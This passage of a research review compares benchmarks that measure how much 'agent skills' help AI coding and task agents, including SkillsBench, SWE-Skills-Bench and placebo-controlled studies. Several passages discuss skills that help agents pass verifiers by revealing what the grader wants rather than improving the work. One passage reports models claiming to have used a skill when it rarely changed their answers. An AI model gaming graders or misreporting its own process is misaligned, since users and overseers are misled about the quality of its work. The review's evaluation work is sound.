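The study also found that the measured effects of 40 of the 98 skills changed sign between two harnesses running the same model, and it cites this as evidence that a skill's value depends on the configuration. That may be true, but noise would produce the same pattern, and each agent attempted each task only once per condition.

Identifying which model gains the most from skills carries the same risk. In SkillsBench, GLM 5.1 in OpenHands gained 25.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI gained 24.8, a difference far too small to rank them on 87 tasks. Comparing subject areas is also risky, because the second-largest gain among the benchmark's eight domains comes from only five tasks.

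Part of the remedy is to correct for the number of comparisons. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, testing all six pairs without a correction gave at least one false alarm 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The correction must cover every comparison the tester made, including any left out of the write-up. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this by default.

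A correction limits false alarms, but it doesn't lower the winner's inflated score. To avoid that inflation, the tester needs to choose the best skill or recipient on one set of tasks, then measure its uplift on a separate set. Rerunning the original tasks is not enough, because the winner may have been lucky in which tasks were included as well as in its runs. However, splitting 87 tasks in half widens each interval from about 7 points either way to about 10.

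## How much do skills help, and why do the benchmarks disagree?

In SkillsBench, skills raise the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points. In SWE-Skills-Bench, they raise the average score by 0.3 points. Both results can be right because SkillsBench pairs well-written skills with tasks that need them, while SWE-Skills-Bench tests popular public skills on software engineering tasks that agents often do well without them.

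### SkillsBench's 16.6 points

Li and colleagues measured an average pass rate of 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them, across 87 tasks and 18 configurations. Every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The average normalised gain was 25.5%, so skills closed about a quarter of the distance to a perfect score.

In the benchmark's first version, from February 2026, the pass rate rose by 16.2 points, from 24.3% to 40.6%. That version had 84 tasks and seven configurations, with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The average gain is similar in the current version, but gains on individual tasks vary more between versions. A task on building Excel pivot tables gained 85.7 points in February and 38.9 in the current version.

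Two other groups have rerun SkillsBench. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, from October 2026, found gains of 4.6 to 19.5 points in its nine configurations, with an average of 12.8. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, listed 36 entries on 19 November 2026 and showed the gains from skills for ten of them, including Gemini 3.7 Flash (+21.0) and Grok 4.6 (+17.6). These ten may be the largest gains, so their average could overstate the typical gain, but they show that some newer models still gain a lot. The benchmark remains hard even with skills. The top entry, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scores 69.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 61.6%.

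The groups get different numbers even for the same configuration. With skills, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 66.5% in Li and colleagues' runs, 62.6% in Vals AI's and 54.0% in the October study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands gained 13.6 points in Li and colleagues' runs and 21.2 in Vals AI's, mostly because it scored lower without skills in Vals AI's runs. Harness versions, model settings and chance could all contribute. Differences of several points between groups are therefore unsurprising, but far too small to explain the gap between 16.6 and 0.3.

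### Ten tasks supply almost half of the gain

The benefit is very uneven. These are the ten tasks that gained most:

| Task | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Uplift (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replaying a language model's prefix cache | 1.9 | 94.4 | +92.6 |
| Detecting network intrusions | 0.0 | 81.5 | +81.5 |
| Comparing hedge fund holdings | 0.0 | 68.5 | +68.5 |
| Finding stations at risk of flooding | 1.9 | 68.5 | +66.7 |
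| Analysing protein expression | 11.1 | 77.8 | +66.7 |
| Finding an earthquake's distance from a plate boundary | 3.7 | 68.5 | +64.8 |
| Auditing software dependencies | 1.9 | 61.1 | +59.3 |
| Parsing the structure of a 3D model | 0.0 | 59.3 | +59.3 |
| Attributing the warming of a lake | 5.6 | 61.1 | +55.6 |
| Scheduling jobs in a factory | 0.0 | 55.6 | +55.6 |

Together these ten tasks supply about 46% of the benchmark's total uplift, and the other 77 tasks gained about 10 points on average.

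Agents almost always failed these ten tasks without a skill, often because they lacked one specific piece of know-how. In the hedge fund task, they couldn't find the right regulatory filings or misread the tables in them. The skill documented where the US Securities and Exchange Commission keeps the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare two quarters. In the factory task, agents wrote schedules that ignored maintenance periods, and the skill showed how to set up an optimisation program that accounts for them.

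But some of the know-how is about passing the test. Li and colleagues recommend that a skill include a task-specific description, "the exact file-format constraint the verifier inspects", and the property that the verifier checks. This is real help if a user needs the same file format. But a skill can also supply a grading rule that the instruction should have contained, as Zhang and Long showed for the flood and earthquake tasks.

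### Where skills do harm

Average pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills on such tasks and describe three patterns:

- The skill recommends a sophisticated method, and the agent neglects a simpler one that would have passed. This happened in a task on adaptive cruise control.
- A generic recipe displaces a better approach that the model would have chosen for itself, as in a task that translates Python code into Scala.
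- The skill directs the agent to a framework or file format that it can't debug. One example is a task on writing rules for Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions.

These explanations are plausible, but the scores are weak evidence of harm. Each task has 54 runs per condition, so one run is worth 1.9 points. The nine tasks that Li and colleagues give as examples lost 1.9 to 7.4 points, or one to four runs. Chance could easily produce losses of that size. The February version included a much larger loss, 39.3 points on a task that merges product taxonomies, but that task is not among the current 87.

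In a clearer case from *SWE-Skills-Bench*, a skill on asyncio, Python's system for running operations concurrently, lowered the average score from 83.2% to 66.2%. Scores fell in all four configurations and on eight of the ten tasks.

The same benchmark also shows how good advice can cause a failure. One task asked for four workflow files in a folder called `ci/`. The skill had a template for this kind of workflow, but the template's first line placed the file in `.github/workflows/`, where GitHub normally looks for it. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, copied that location too and failed 14 of the 16 checks. It had passed all 16 without the skill.

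Misplaced files seem to be a common problem. In 118 pairs of runs, the score fell by at least 50 points with the skill, and in 39 of these the output of the agent with the skill was missing or in the wrong place. But the score rose by at least 50 points in about 122 other pairs, and a fair comparison would count how often the agent without the skill made the same mistake in those pairs.

### SWE-Skills-Bench's 0.3 points

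The 98 skills in SWE-Skills-Bench come from a public marketplace's leaderboard. The researchers matched each skill with a real GitHub repository, and a language model read the skill and wrote ten coding tasks that should use it. A model also wrote the tests. The researchers ran the tasks on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini or Kimi K2.6, and on Claude Code with Kimi K2.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. These four configurations gave 3,920 pairs of runs.

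Agents scored 76.6% on average without the skills and 76.9% with them. Every configuration's average changed by less than one percentage point. For 92 of the 98 skills, the test found no significant effect, although ten tasks per skill are too few to detect a small one. The benchmark's first version, with 49 skills and roughly 565 tasks, had similar results. In that version, 39 skills produced no improvement, and the average gain was 1.2%.

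The researchers loaded each skill in full at the start of the with-skill run, so agents can't have missed it. In SkillsBench, agents had to open the skills themselves, and in some configurations they opened one in only about half of the runs.

The benchmarks also differ in how they score. SWE-Skills-Bench records the share of checks that an agent passes, while SkillsBench's verifiers mostly give full credit or none. If a skill helps an agent pass the last of 16 checks, the agent's score rises by 6 points under the first rule and by 100 under the second. This could hide some useful skills, but in 69% of the pairs the two runs had identical results, so changing the scoring rule would not separate them.

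High scores without skills don't explain the whole gap either. In SWE-Skills-Bench, agents without skills had 23.4 points left to gain, and skills added 0.3, a normalised gain of about 1.5%. The normalised gain in SkillsBench is 25.5%.

### Do the models already know the domain?

Models have seen a great deal of code in training, so a page of advice on a popular web framework may help them little. In SkillsBench's February results, software engineering gained 4.5 points and mathematics 6.0, the two smallest gains of the 11 domains. Manufacturing gained 41.9 points and healthcare 51.9. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to training data covering some fields much better than others.

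If this is right, most of the disagreement disappears when only software tasks are compared. But the domain averages are based on very few tasks. Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the February version, points out that healthcare had two tasks and manufacturing three. Even software engineering had only about 17, which gives an interval of roughly 17 points either way under the previous section's assumptions. In the current version, the prefix-cache task alone adds 5.8 points to the average of the 16 software tasks, so one piece of missing know-how can matter a lot even in a domain that models know well.

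A skill's effect depends more on whether the model already does what the skill recommends. SWE-Skills-Bench gives an example with Vitest, a testing tool for JavaScript. The project's dependencies were missing at the start, so an agent had to install them before it could test its code. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex did this on four of ten tasks without the skill and on all ten with it, and its average score rose by 41 points. The other three configurations installed the dependencies on nine or ten tasks without the skill, and it had no consistent effect on their scores.

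An agent can also know everything in a skill and still fail the task for another reason. In 1,398 pairs, both runs failed at least one check and passed exactly the same ones. For 35 of the skills with no significant effect, the average score without the skill was below 80%, which left room to improve, but 20 of those skills changed the average by less than 2 points. Perhaps their advice didn't address what went wrong, or the tests required a particular implementation that neither the task nor the skill specified.

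### Hand-picked and public skills

SkillsBench's skills are much better than the average public skill. Li and colleagues rated skills out of 12 for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. Public skills averaged 6.2, while those in the benchmark averaged 10.1. They call this an "optimistic scenario".

The skills may also fit their tasks unusually well. The benchmark's rules require independent skills, but Evaluating Evals found that every skill file it examined had been added by the author of the task it was for. The skill for the hedge fund task included a script whose example compared the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as the task. The script doesn't contain the answer, but it is more convenient than anything a user would normally find.

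*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* tested how much this matters by swapping the skills on the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill. The researchers collected 124,425 public skills from two marketplaces and removed duplicates, incomplete skills, those not in English and those with fewer than 100 downloads, which left 37,596. For each task, they used text search and then a language model to choose the five most relevant skills. Three configurations each attempted every task three times with no skill, three times with the benchmark's skill and three times with each of the five public skills, for 1,449 runs in total.

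| Configuration | No skill (%) | Benchmark skill (%) | Most relevant public skill (%) | Average of five public skills (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2 | 49.3 | 42.0 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0 | 44.9 | 40.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4 | 18.8 | 14.5 | 16.5 |

On average, the benchmark's skills added 10.1 points and the public skills added 4.4. Neither figure is precise with only 23 tasks, but the comparison is the most direct evidence that hand-picking matters. It may understate the difference, since five relevant skills out of 37,596 are probably better than what a hurried user would install. The instructions also required agents to use whichever skill they had, which removes the risk that an agent ignores it.

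A skill's relevance was an imperfect guide to its usefulness. In one task, agents had to standardise laboratory results, which included working out the original unit of each value and removing incomplete records. The top-ranked skill was a medical unit converter, but it required the original units as input. The second-ranked skill covered the cleaning and included thresholds for spotting implausible values.

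The researchers therefore tried another ranking. They had a language model break each task into its basic operations and score how well each skill supported them: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for none and −1 for advice that conflicted with the task. The skill with the highest average score became the new first choice. On average, these first choices added 9.7 points, almost as much as the benchmark's own skills. However, the new ranking produced only three or four more passes out of 69 than the original in each configuration. The researchers also designed it after seeing results from the same tasks, so it needs a test on new ones.

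If public skills kept the same share of the uplift on software tasks, the 4.5 points from February would shrink to about 2. This estimate is rough because it combines imprecise numbers from different models, but it suggests that domain and skill quality together could account for most of the disagreement between the benchmarks.

### Length and number

In SkillsBench, tasks with long skills gained less. Li and colleagues divided the tasks by the total length of their SKILL.md files:

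| Length | Tasks | Uplift (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shortest quarter | 22 | +19.0 |
| Second quarter | 22 | +21.5 |
| Next 45% | 38 | +14.5 |
| Longest 5% | 5 | +0.7 |

They conclude that focused instructions work better than comprehensive ones. This may be good advice, but the table only weakly supports it. The last row has only five tasks, so one more task like the ten in the earlier table would have raised its average by about 11 points. People also probably write longer skills for more complicated tasks, so the gain may be smaller because of the task rather than the skill's length. A better test would give agents short and long versions of the same skill.

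Gains vary with the number of skills in a similar way. In SkillsBench, tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Again, these groups contain different tasks. The number of skills can't explain why SWE-Skills-Bench found such small gains, because its agents received one skill at a time, and tasks with one skill gained a lot in SkillsBench.

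There is better evidence that agents have trouble combining several skills. Another experiment in the October study used the 41 SkillsBench tasks with at least three skills, keeping the skills the same but changing the instructions for using them. GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 7.3 points over using no skills when it was given only a general request to consult them, and 13.8 points when it was given a plan that specified which skill to use at each step and which intermediate files to pass on. DeepSeek's gain rose from 4.9 to 16.3 points, and Qwen's from 9.8 to 16.3.

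In a task on reading receipts, the plan told the agent to save the scanned text before extracting dates and totals. GPT-5.5 failed all three runs without the plan and passed all three with it. In one successful run, it went back to the saved text, corrected the extracted data and rebuilt the spreadsheet. But the researchers wrote the plans by hand for each task, so part of the gain may come from having a good plan rather than from using the skills better.

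### How task selection raises the average

SkillsBench's reviewers run each proposed task with and without its skills before accepting it. Under their criteria, a task must be "significantly easier with Skills than without". BenchFlow, which maintains the benchmark, also aims for tasks on which the best models score below 50%, so there is usually plenty of room for improvement.

Rejecting tasks on which the skill makes no difference is a sensible way to build a benchmark that distinguishes good use of skills from bad, but it raises the average uplift. Suppose people submit 100 tasks, and the skill adds 20 points on 50 of them and nothing on the other 50. The average uplift is 10 points. If the reviewers reject the second 50, the average becomes 20, although no skill has improved.

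The reviewers may also accept a few tasks because of lucky trial runs. New runs remove the inflation this causes, but not the inflation from rejecting tasks on which skills truly have no effect.

The size of the effect depends on how many of the 313 rejected submissions failed for this reason rather than for faulty tests, unrealistic data or leaked answers. If 50 did, and their skills made no difference, including them would lower the average uplift from 16.6 to about 10.5 points. Under the same assumption, including 87 would lower it to 8.3, and including all 313 would lower it to 3.6. The average could be lower still if some of the skills did harm.

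So the 16.6 points are not an estimate of what a user gains by installing a typical skill for a typical job, but they do show that agents can often use written know-how when a task requires it and someone has supplied a suitable skill. Selection can't explain the increase from 0% to 68.5% on the hedge fund task, where agents had 54 attempts in each condition.

Company tests can have the same problem. NVIDIA has tested more than 300 "verified" skills for its own products, comparing results with and without each skill in two harnesses. If a skill has to do well in this test to be called verified, an average over verified skills will leave out the skills that failed.

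SWE-Skills-Bench has no such filter, but the way it creates tasks may bias its result downwards. The model that writes each task has already read the skill, and its detailed specification includes background, a list of files and acceptance criteria. Some of the skill's advice may end up in the specification, where the agent without the skill can read it too. This is the reverse of the hidden grading rules that Zhang and Long found in SkillsBench. Researchers could measure the bias by having people who haven't seen the skills rewrite the specifications.

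## Is it the skill's content or just the extra text?

The skill's content helps mainly when it teaches something the model can't already do. On tasks governed by a rule that models couldn't guess, the right skill raised success from 0% to between 72% and 100%, while irrelevant skills had no effect. On tasks that models can mostly do already, the content often makes no measurable improvement, and the extra text can lower scores by a few points.

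Besides know-how, a skill adds a page or more of text, presented as official-looking instructions, and a cue that the task needs care. Comparing results with and without the skill can't separate their effects. SkillsBench's average gain of 16.6 points could include some of each.

### What a placebo measures

The usual control is a placebo skill, an irrelevant skill of the same length and format. Running it on the same tasks splits a skill's total effect in two:

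$$\underbrace{\text{skill} - \text{none}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(\text{placebo} - \text{none})}_{\text{extra text}} + \underbrace{(\text{skill} - \text{placebo})}_{\text{content}}$$

*Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) used this control in WebDev-Skills-Bench, which tests 31 public skills on 50 web development projects. Each project has 20 tasks that build on one another, and the agent gets two attempts at each. Two annotators considered all 1,550 skill-project pairs and kept the 117 in which the skill covers the project's main technology. Four models then worked on the projects with no skill, with the matching skill and with a placebo, three times each.

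The placebo was another web development skill that the annotators had judged irrelevant to the project and that was within 5% of the matching skill's length. Only SKILL.md went into the prompt. Scripts and reference files stayed on disk, so they couldn't affect the match in length.

The matching skills lowered all four models' average scores:

| Model | Total (points) | Placebo minus none | Skill minus placebo |
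|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the sum is −4.2 = −3.3 − 0.9. Most of the loss, 3.3 points, occurred even with an irrelevant skill, so the obvious remedy is to shorten the skill or stop loading it. Better advice at the same length would have to make up for those 3.3 points before it produced any gain.

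For GPT-5.1, the skill's total effect was −1.3, with −0.2 from the extra text and −1.1 from the skill's content. Because the extra text made almost no difference, shortening the skill would help only if it removed bad advice. Someone needs to review what the skill recommends.

Sonnet and GPT-5.1 have nearly the same content terms, at −0.9 and −1.1, but differ in how they respond to the placebo. Yang and Fan's labels, "length-distracted" for Sonnet and "content-misled" for GPT-5.1, therefore exaggerate the difference between them. The evidence for GPT-5.1 is also thin, since the 95% interval for its total effect runs from −3.4 to +0.5. Sonnet's average score without a skill varied by 4.4 points across its three repeats, which is as large as its total effect.

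Although the averages don't show it, the matching skill raised the score in 17% to 36% of pairs, depending on the model. Yang and Fan report that in most of these pairs, the skill also beat the placebo. The share was 60% for Sonnet, 64% for DeepSeek, 71% for GPT-5.1 and 95% for Qwen.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison includes only pairs in which the skill had already beaten the no-skill runs. If all three conditions were equally good and differed only by luck, a skill that beat the no-skill runs would also beat the placebo about two times in three, ignoring ties. Only Qwen is clearly above that rate.

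The losses fell mainly on easy tasks, where scores dropped by 4.0 to 10.7 points. In one case, Sonnet's first attempt failed both with and without the skill because the form's heading and button both read "Create Blog", and the test couldn't distinguish them. On its second attempt without the skill, Sonnet renamed the button "Submit" and passed. With the skill, which recommends labels that restate the operation, it renamed the button "Create Blog Post". The test still couldn't distinguish the button from the heading, and the chain ended there.

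### An irrelevant skill is not inert

"Placebo minus none" can include more than the effect of length, because a model may act on irrelevant text. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) filled a model's prompt with solutions to unrelated problems. Accuracy fell by 16.4 points, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched the answer to one of those problems. The model seems to have copied many of those answers, which is a different problem from losing track of a long prompt. These prompts ran to nearly 19,000 tokens, while *Agent Skills* found that 99% of SKILL.md files are under 9,253 tokens, so a typical placebo skill probably does less harm.

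Irrelevant text can also make an agent do unnecessary work. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced part of an agent's running summary with invented details of the same format and length. The agent looked up more information in all 20 repeats, and made 18% more lookups than an agent with no summary.

Sonnet may have lost some of its 3.3 points by following the placebo's advice, since the placebo in WebDev-Skills-Bench is a web development skill for the wrong kind of project. If so, shortening the matching skill would recover less than 3.3 points. Testers could check by using placebos on several topics and at several lengths. A loss that grows with length but is similar across topics would suggest that the extra text distracts the model, while a loss that varies by topic would suggest that the advice misleads it.

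Even a placebo can help. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, tested a published skill on the Associated Press's style rules for news writing. Their placebo gave general advice on writing and checking news and contained none of the rules the verifier checks. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 9 of 44 tasks with the placebo and 1 of 44 without it. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL passed 8 of 68 with the placebo and none without it.

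Chettupalli and Dingari think the placebo reminded both models of newsroom conventions they already knew. With the placebo, Haiku wrote "over" instead of "more than" in 12 of the 31 news briefs that needed the substitution, and it never did so without the placebo. The real skill helped far more, adding 80 points in a preliminary test with 20 tasks per condition.

The choice of placebo therefore affects what counts as content. The benefit of reminding the model that it is doing newsroom work is included in "skill minus placebo" if the placebo is about office supplies, but in "placebo minus none" if the placebo is about journalism. Either choice is reasonable, and a tester who runs both kinds can estimate how much the reminder helps.

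In a separate study with maths questions, a placebo about general work habits lowered Haiku's score by 5.6 points and Nemotron's by 11.3. These figures probably exaggerate the harm, because each test stopped once the results looked bad enough.

In the same study, Chettupalli and Dingari wrote a skill with deliberately wrong shortcuts for testing whether numbers are prime and for dividing large numbers. It lowered Haiku's score by 31 points but raised Nemotron's by 5.7 over 600 questions, although that gain could be due to chance. Without the skill, Nemotron hit its limit of 16,000 tokens in 35% of its answers. With the skill, which included instructions to trust short rules over long calculations, that share fell to 1%. Finishing more answers apparently raised Nemotron's score by more than the bad advice lowered it. Since the placebo had lowered Nemotron's score, "skill minus placebo" would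 have made the wrong shortcuts look helpful.

### Familiar tasks and missing knowledge

Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, compared tasks that models can already do with tasks that need information they lack. SkillCenter is a library of 216,938 skills. The experiments used four conditions:

- no skill
- three skills that a keyword search of the library's titles retrieved
- a placebo made up of three fixed, irrelevant skills of matching length
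- the one skill that the task needs (only for tasks that need one)

The familiar tasks came from areas such as database queries, file conversion and graph algorithms. For the unfamiliar ones, Sha and colleagues invented arbitrary conventions, such as a custom checksum, and described each only in its own skill. They also wrote 18 tasks whose answers are details documented in real SkillCenter skills, such as the dose of a reagent in a particular experiment.

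| Model | Familiar: no skill (%) | Familiar: retrieved skills (%) | Familiar: placebo (%) | Invented conventions: needed skill (%) | Facts from real skills: needed skill (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 96 | 96 | 98 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 83 | 84 | 72 | 72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 93 | 91 | 91 | 100 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 92 | 93 | 99 | 61 |

On both kinds of unfamiliar task, every model scored 0% in the other three conditions. The placebo didn't raise scores on these tasks, so extra text can't explain gains this large.

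On familiar tasks, retrieved skills did no better than the placebo for any model, and Haiku did worse by about the same amount with either. But the models were already passing 87% to 96% of these tasks, so even perfect advice could have added little. The retrieved skills may also have been nearly as irrelevant as the placebo. In the test with facts from real skills, the library always contained the right skill, yet the search returned things like a recipe for the machine-learning software TensorFlow. The comparison is therefore good evidence against loading whatever a title search returns, but it doesn't test relevant advice very well.

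The two tests with unfamiliar tasks also measure different abilities. The checksum skill gives a rule that the model has to apply to new data, which is roughly what a skill is for. With the reagent skill, the model only has to find the dose and repeat it, and SkillsBench would reject such a skill for leaking the answer. All of these models answered in a single response without tools, so the results may not apply to agents that can search, run code and correct themselves.

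Huang's study of model-written skills for data science, which found no reliable benefit, included a similar control. For each skill, Huang wrote a placebo about setting up office supplies, with the same layout and a token count within 1%. The average pass rates were 68.3% with no skill, 66.9% with the placebo and 67.5% with the real skill. The decomposition is

$$-0.8 = -1.4 + 0.6$$

and all three figures are compatible with zero. The interval for the content effect runs from −2.2 to +3.4 points, so a small benefit is still possible.

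In the data-preparation tasks, the skill lowered scores from 57.1% to 50.8%. Conflicting instructions can cause failures. Huang gives an example in which the task says to replace missing ages with the median, a skill's reference notes recommend copying the previous value, and the model follows the notes. But the office-supplies placebo, which contained no advice about missing data, lowered the same scores to 52.4%, so conflicting data advice probably explains only a small part of the average drop. Chance may explain much of the rest, because the whole drop amounts to eight results out of 126.

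Huang's study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also answered in a single response. It didn't include an expert-written skill to check that good advice raises pass rates on these tasks. Only 17 of the 56 tasks had no-skill pass rates between 30% and 80%, where a skill has the most room to help or harm.

### Taking a skill apart

A placebo replaces the whole skill. To find out which part matters, testers can change one feature and keep the rest.

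Yang and Fan took five skill–project pairs in which the skill had helped and removed one kind of content at a time. On average, the whole skill raised the score by 5.1 points. Removing its warnings about what not to do lowered the score by 3.1 points, removing its positive rules made no difference, and removing its example code raised the score by 0.7. The effect of the example code differed widely between models, raising DeepSeek's score by 8.3 points and lowering Sonnet's by 15.3.

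Yang and Fan conclude that warnings are the most reliable part, citing a test on individual tasks with p = 0.008. However, one early failure can end a chain of tasks, so the results within a project are not independent and the p-value is probably too small. Their interval based on the 20 model-project combinations is −3.3 to +9.8, which includes zero.

Removing a part also shortens the skill. The example code accounts for about 23% of the SKILL.md tokens, so Sonnet may have improved without it partly because the prompt was shorter. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the placebo hurt Qwen as much as Sonnet, but Qwen did worse without the examples. A cleaner test would replace each removed part with irrelevant text of the same length.

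Huang also removed worked examples and reference notes, separately and together. The average pass rates, including the one with no skill, all fell between 67.3% and 68.5%, so there was no sign that a useful part was cancelling out a harmful one.

**Swapping the name or the body.** Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, gave 12 models 300 logic problems along with a skill on forward chaining, which means starting from known facts and applying rules one step at a time. They also reworded the skill, put its instructions under another skill's name, and put different instructions under its own name. These three models gained the most from the original:

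| Condition | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-nano | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No skill (% correct) | 29 | 39 | 57 |
| Original skill (points) | +52 | +49 | +17 |
| Reworded | +56 | +47 | +14 |
| Same instructions, different name | +50 | +43 | +16 |
| Same name, different instructions | −1 | +7 | +1 |
| Skill from another field | 0 | +2 | +1 |

The gains clearly depend on the instructions. The skill's name has little effect once the model has the text, though it can still influence whether an agent opens the skill.

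It is less clear what the instructions did. Half of the statements in these problems are true, so guessing would score about 50%, but two models scored well below that without a skill. They may often have given no usable answer. The skill specified both an output format and a method, so either could explain why their scores changed. The other nine models changed by 5 points or less with the original skill, so we can learn little about them from the swaps. In a second test, on competition maths problems, no version of the skill changed any model's accuracy by more than 5 points.

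Asking a model whether it used a skill can't replace these experiments, because its claim is poor evidence that the skill affected the result. Hu and colleagues asked models this after each logic problem, and the models claimed to have used the skill in 95% of runs. The answer differed from the one the same model gave without the skill in only about a third of runs, and the claims didn't help identify those runs. A model might, however, use a skill and still reach the same answer.

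**Changing the level of detail.** Xu and Wu rewrote the skills for their 30 SkillsBench tasks in four ways while trying to keep the essential information the same. One version stated principles and decision rules, and another gave a step-by-step checklist. GPT-5.5 passed 58.0% of runs with the principles and 58.7% with the checklist, while DeepSeek V4-Flash passed 52.0% and 45.3%. Neither model's difference is statistically significant.

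Every version of the skills, including the originals, beat having no skill, by 27 to 36 points for GPT-5.5 and by 18 to 26 for DeepSeek. So a skill's information seems to matter more than whether it reads like a textbook or a checklist. The study had no placebo, though. In other experiments, most placebos changed scores by only a few points, but the journalism placebo added 18 points to Haiku's score, so the whole gain can't safely be credited to the skills' specific advice.

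**Making the advice wrong.** Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared pairs of skills on the same topic, one with a correct rule and the other with an incorrect one. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no skill, 40% with correct skills and 20% with incorrect ones. An incorrect skill matches the correct one more closely than an ordinary placebo does, because it covers the same topic. But an incorrect rule can itself hurt performance, so the 20-point gap between correct and incorrect skills may overstate the value of the correct rule. The researchers report no measure of uncertainty, and the gap is only about six tasks.

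### A fact, a procedure or what the grader wants

Suppose a skill beats every placebo. Its content could still be useful for quite different reasons:

- It supplies a missing fact, such as the location of a regulator's filings or the formula for an invented checksum.
- It supplies a better procedure, as when the Vitest skill got one agent to install a project's dependencies before testing its code.
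- It reveals what the grader wants, such as the map projection in the earthquake task.

The first two should help with real work. The third helps only if users want what the grader rewards, as they might with a company's house style.

Most skills mix all three. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* advises skill writers to list the required software versions, give executable steps and check the final file. Checking the file could prevent a real mistake or satisfy a quirk of the verifier, depending on what is checked.

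Subtracting the placebo score from the skill score can't show whether a skill's content improved the model's work or only helped it pass the tests. In one WebDev-Skills-Bench project, Sonnet scored 0% without a skill, 0% with the placebo and 18% with the matching skill, so the whole gain came from the content. The first task was to put two containers on a web page. Without the skill, Sonnet created both but left one empty, and the test failed because an empty container has no visible size. The skill included advice to add text and make elements explicitly visible, which might be good web design or just a way to pass the visibility check.

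Testers can separate these benefits by adding conditions one at a time. Here is an invented example:

| Condition | Pass rate (%) | Increase (points) | Likely source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original instruction, no skill | 20 | | |
| Instruction that also states the grader's requirements | 35 | +15 | What the grader wants |
| The same, plus the skill's facts as plain documentation | 50 | +15 | Missing facts |
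| The same instruction, plus the full skill | 60 | +10 | Procedure |

If the skill also scores 60% with the original instruction, an ordinary test would report an uplift of 40 points, but only 25 of those points come from facts and procedure. The documentation should contain every fact in the skill but no recommended steps, and irrelevant text can pad it to the skill's length. The split between facts and procedure also depends on which is added first, because a procedure may be useless to an agent that lacks the facts. Testing the procedure without the facts would show whether it is.

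Xu and Wu's version with principles is the closest existing test to the documentation condition, but it included decision rules as well as facts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the facts.

Even the last 10 points might not require a good procedure. A skill that says to check the output may help only by making the agent work longer, and an agent without the skill might do equally well with the same effort. A tester can check this by measuring how much work the agent does with the skill and then having it do as much without one, for example by reviewing its answer or by making two attempts and choosing between them. The agent must choose without seeing the verifier's results.

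Giving both conditions the same token limit, as SkillBuffBench does, doesn't ensure equal effort, because an agent can stop long before it reaches the limit. Total token counts are also a poor measure of effort. In WebDev-Skills-Bench, token use rose by 72% to 394% with the matching skill, but some of that increase came from reading the skill. The highest figure, DeepSeek's, was also inflated because its runs without a skill often failed early and used few tokens. Yang and Fan, Huang, and Xu and Wu did not run an equal-compute condition, so extra effort could explain some of their gains.

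More detailed grading can help too. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) turns a verifier's checks into a list of task requirements and scores each one. On the earthquake task, these scores could show whether the skill helps agents find the right earthquake or only helps them match the expected distance.

*SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) measures how often an agent produces a result separately from how often that result is correct. It tests a method for having a model improve its own skills, using Claude Opus 4.5 on 77 SkillsBench tasks. With the improved skills, the agent produced something to grade on 72.7% of tasks, about 26 percentage points more than with no skill. In both conditions, 57.1% of the graded results passed, so the whole gain in passed tasks came from finishing more often. The extra tasks it finished were probably harder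 than average, so the quality of its work may have improved somewhat even though the pass rate stayed the same.

Gautam and colleagues also used a second grader that has no access to the benchmark's tests. If a skill helps only by revealing what the original verifier rewards, it should lose its advantage under a grader that rewards different things. The improved skills kept their advantage, closing between 47% and 67% of the gap between ordinary model-written skills and human-written ones across the two graders.

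## Do weaker or stronger models gain more?

Neither weaker nor stronger models consistently gain more. In SkillsBench, a model's score without skills barely predicts how many points skills will add. Other studies find a pattern, but it often depends on how they measure the gain. The most troubling result is that some weak models do worse with a skill that helps a strong one.

Weaker models might gain more because a skill supplies know-how that stronger models already have (levelling). Alternatively, stronger models might gain more because a skill helps only a model that can follow it (amplification).

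### The case for levelling

Li and colleagues point out that MiniMax M2.7 passes 34.9% of SkillsBench with skills, while the stronger GLM 5.1 passes 32.7% without them. Several open-weight models gained more than 20 points with skills, including GLM 5.1 (+25.7), DeepSeek V4 Pro (+23.2) and Kimi K2.6 (+20.6). Claude Opus 4.8 started at 45.7% and gained only 8.4 points.

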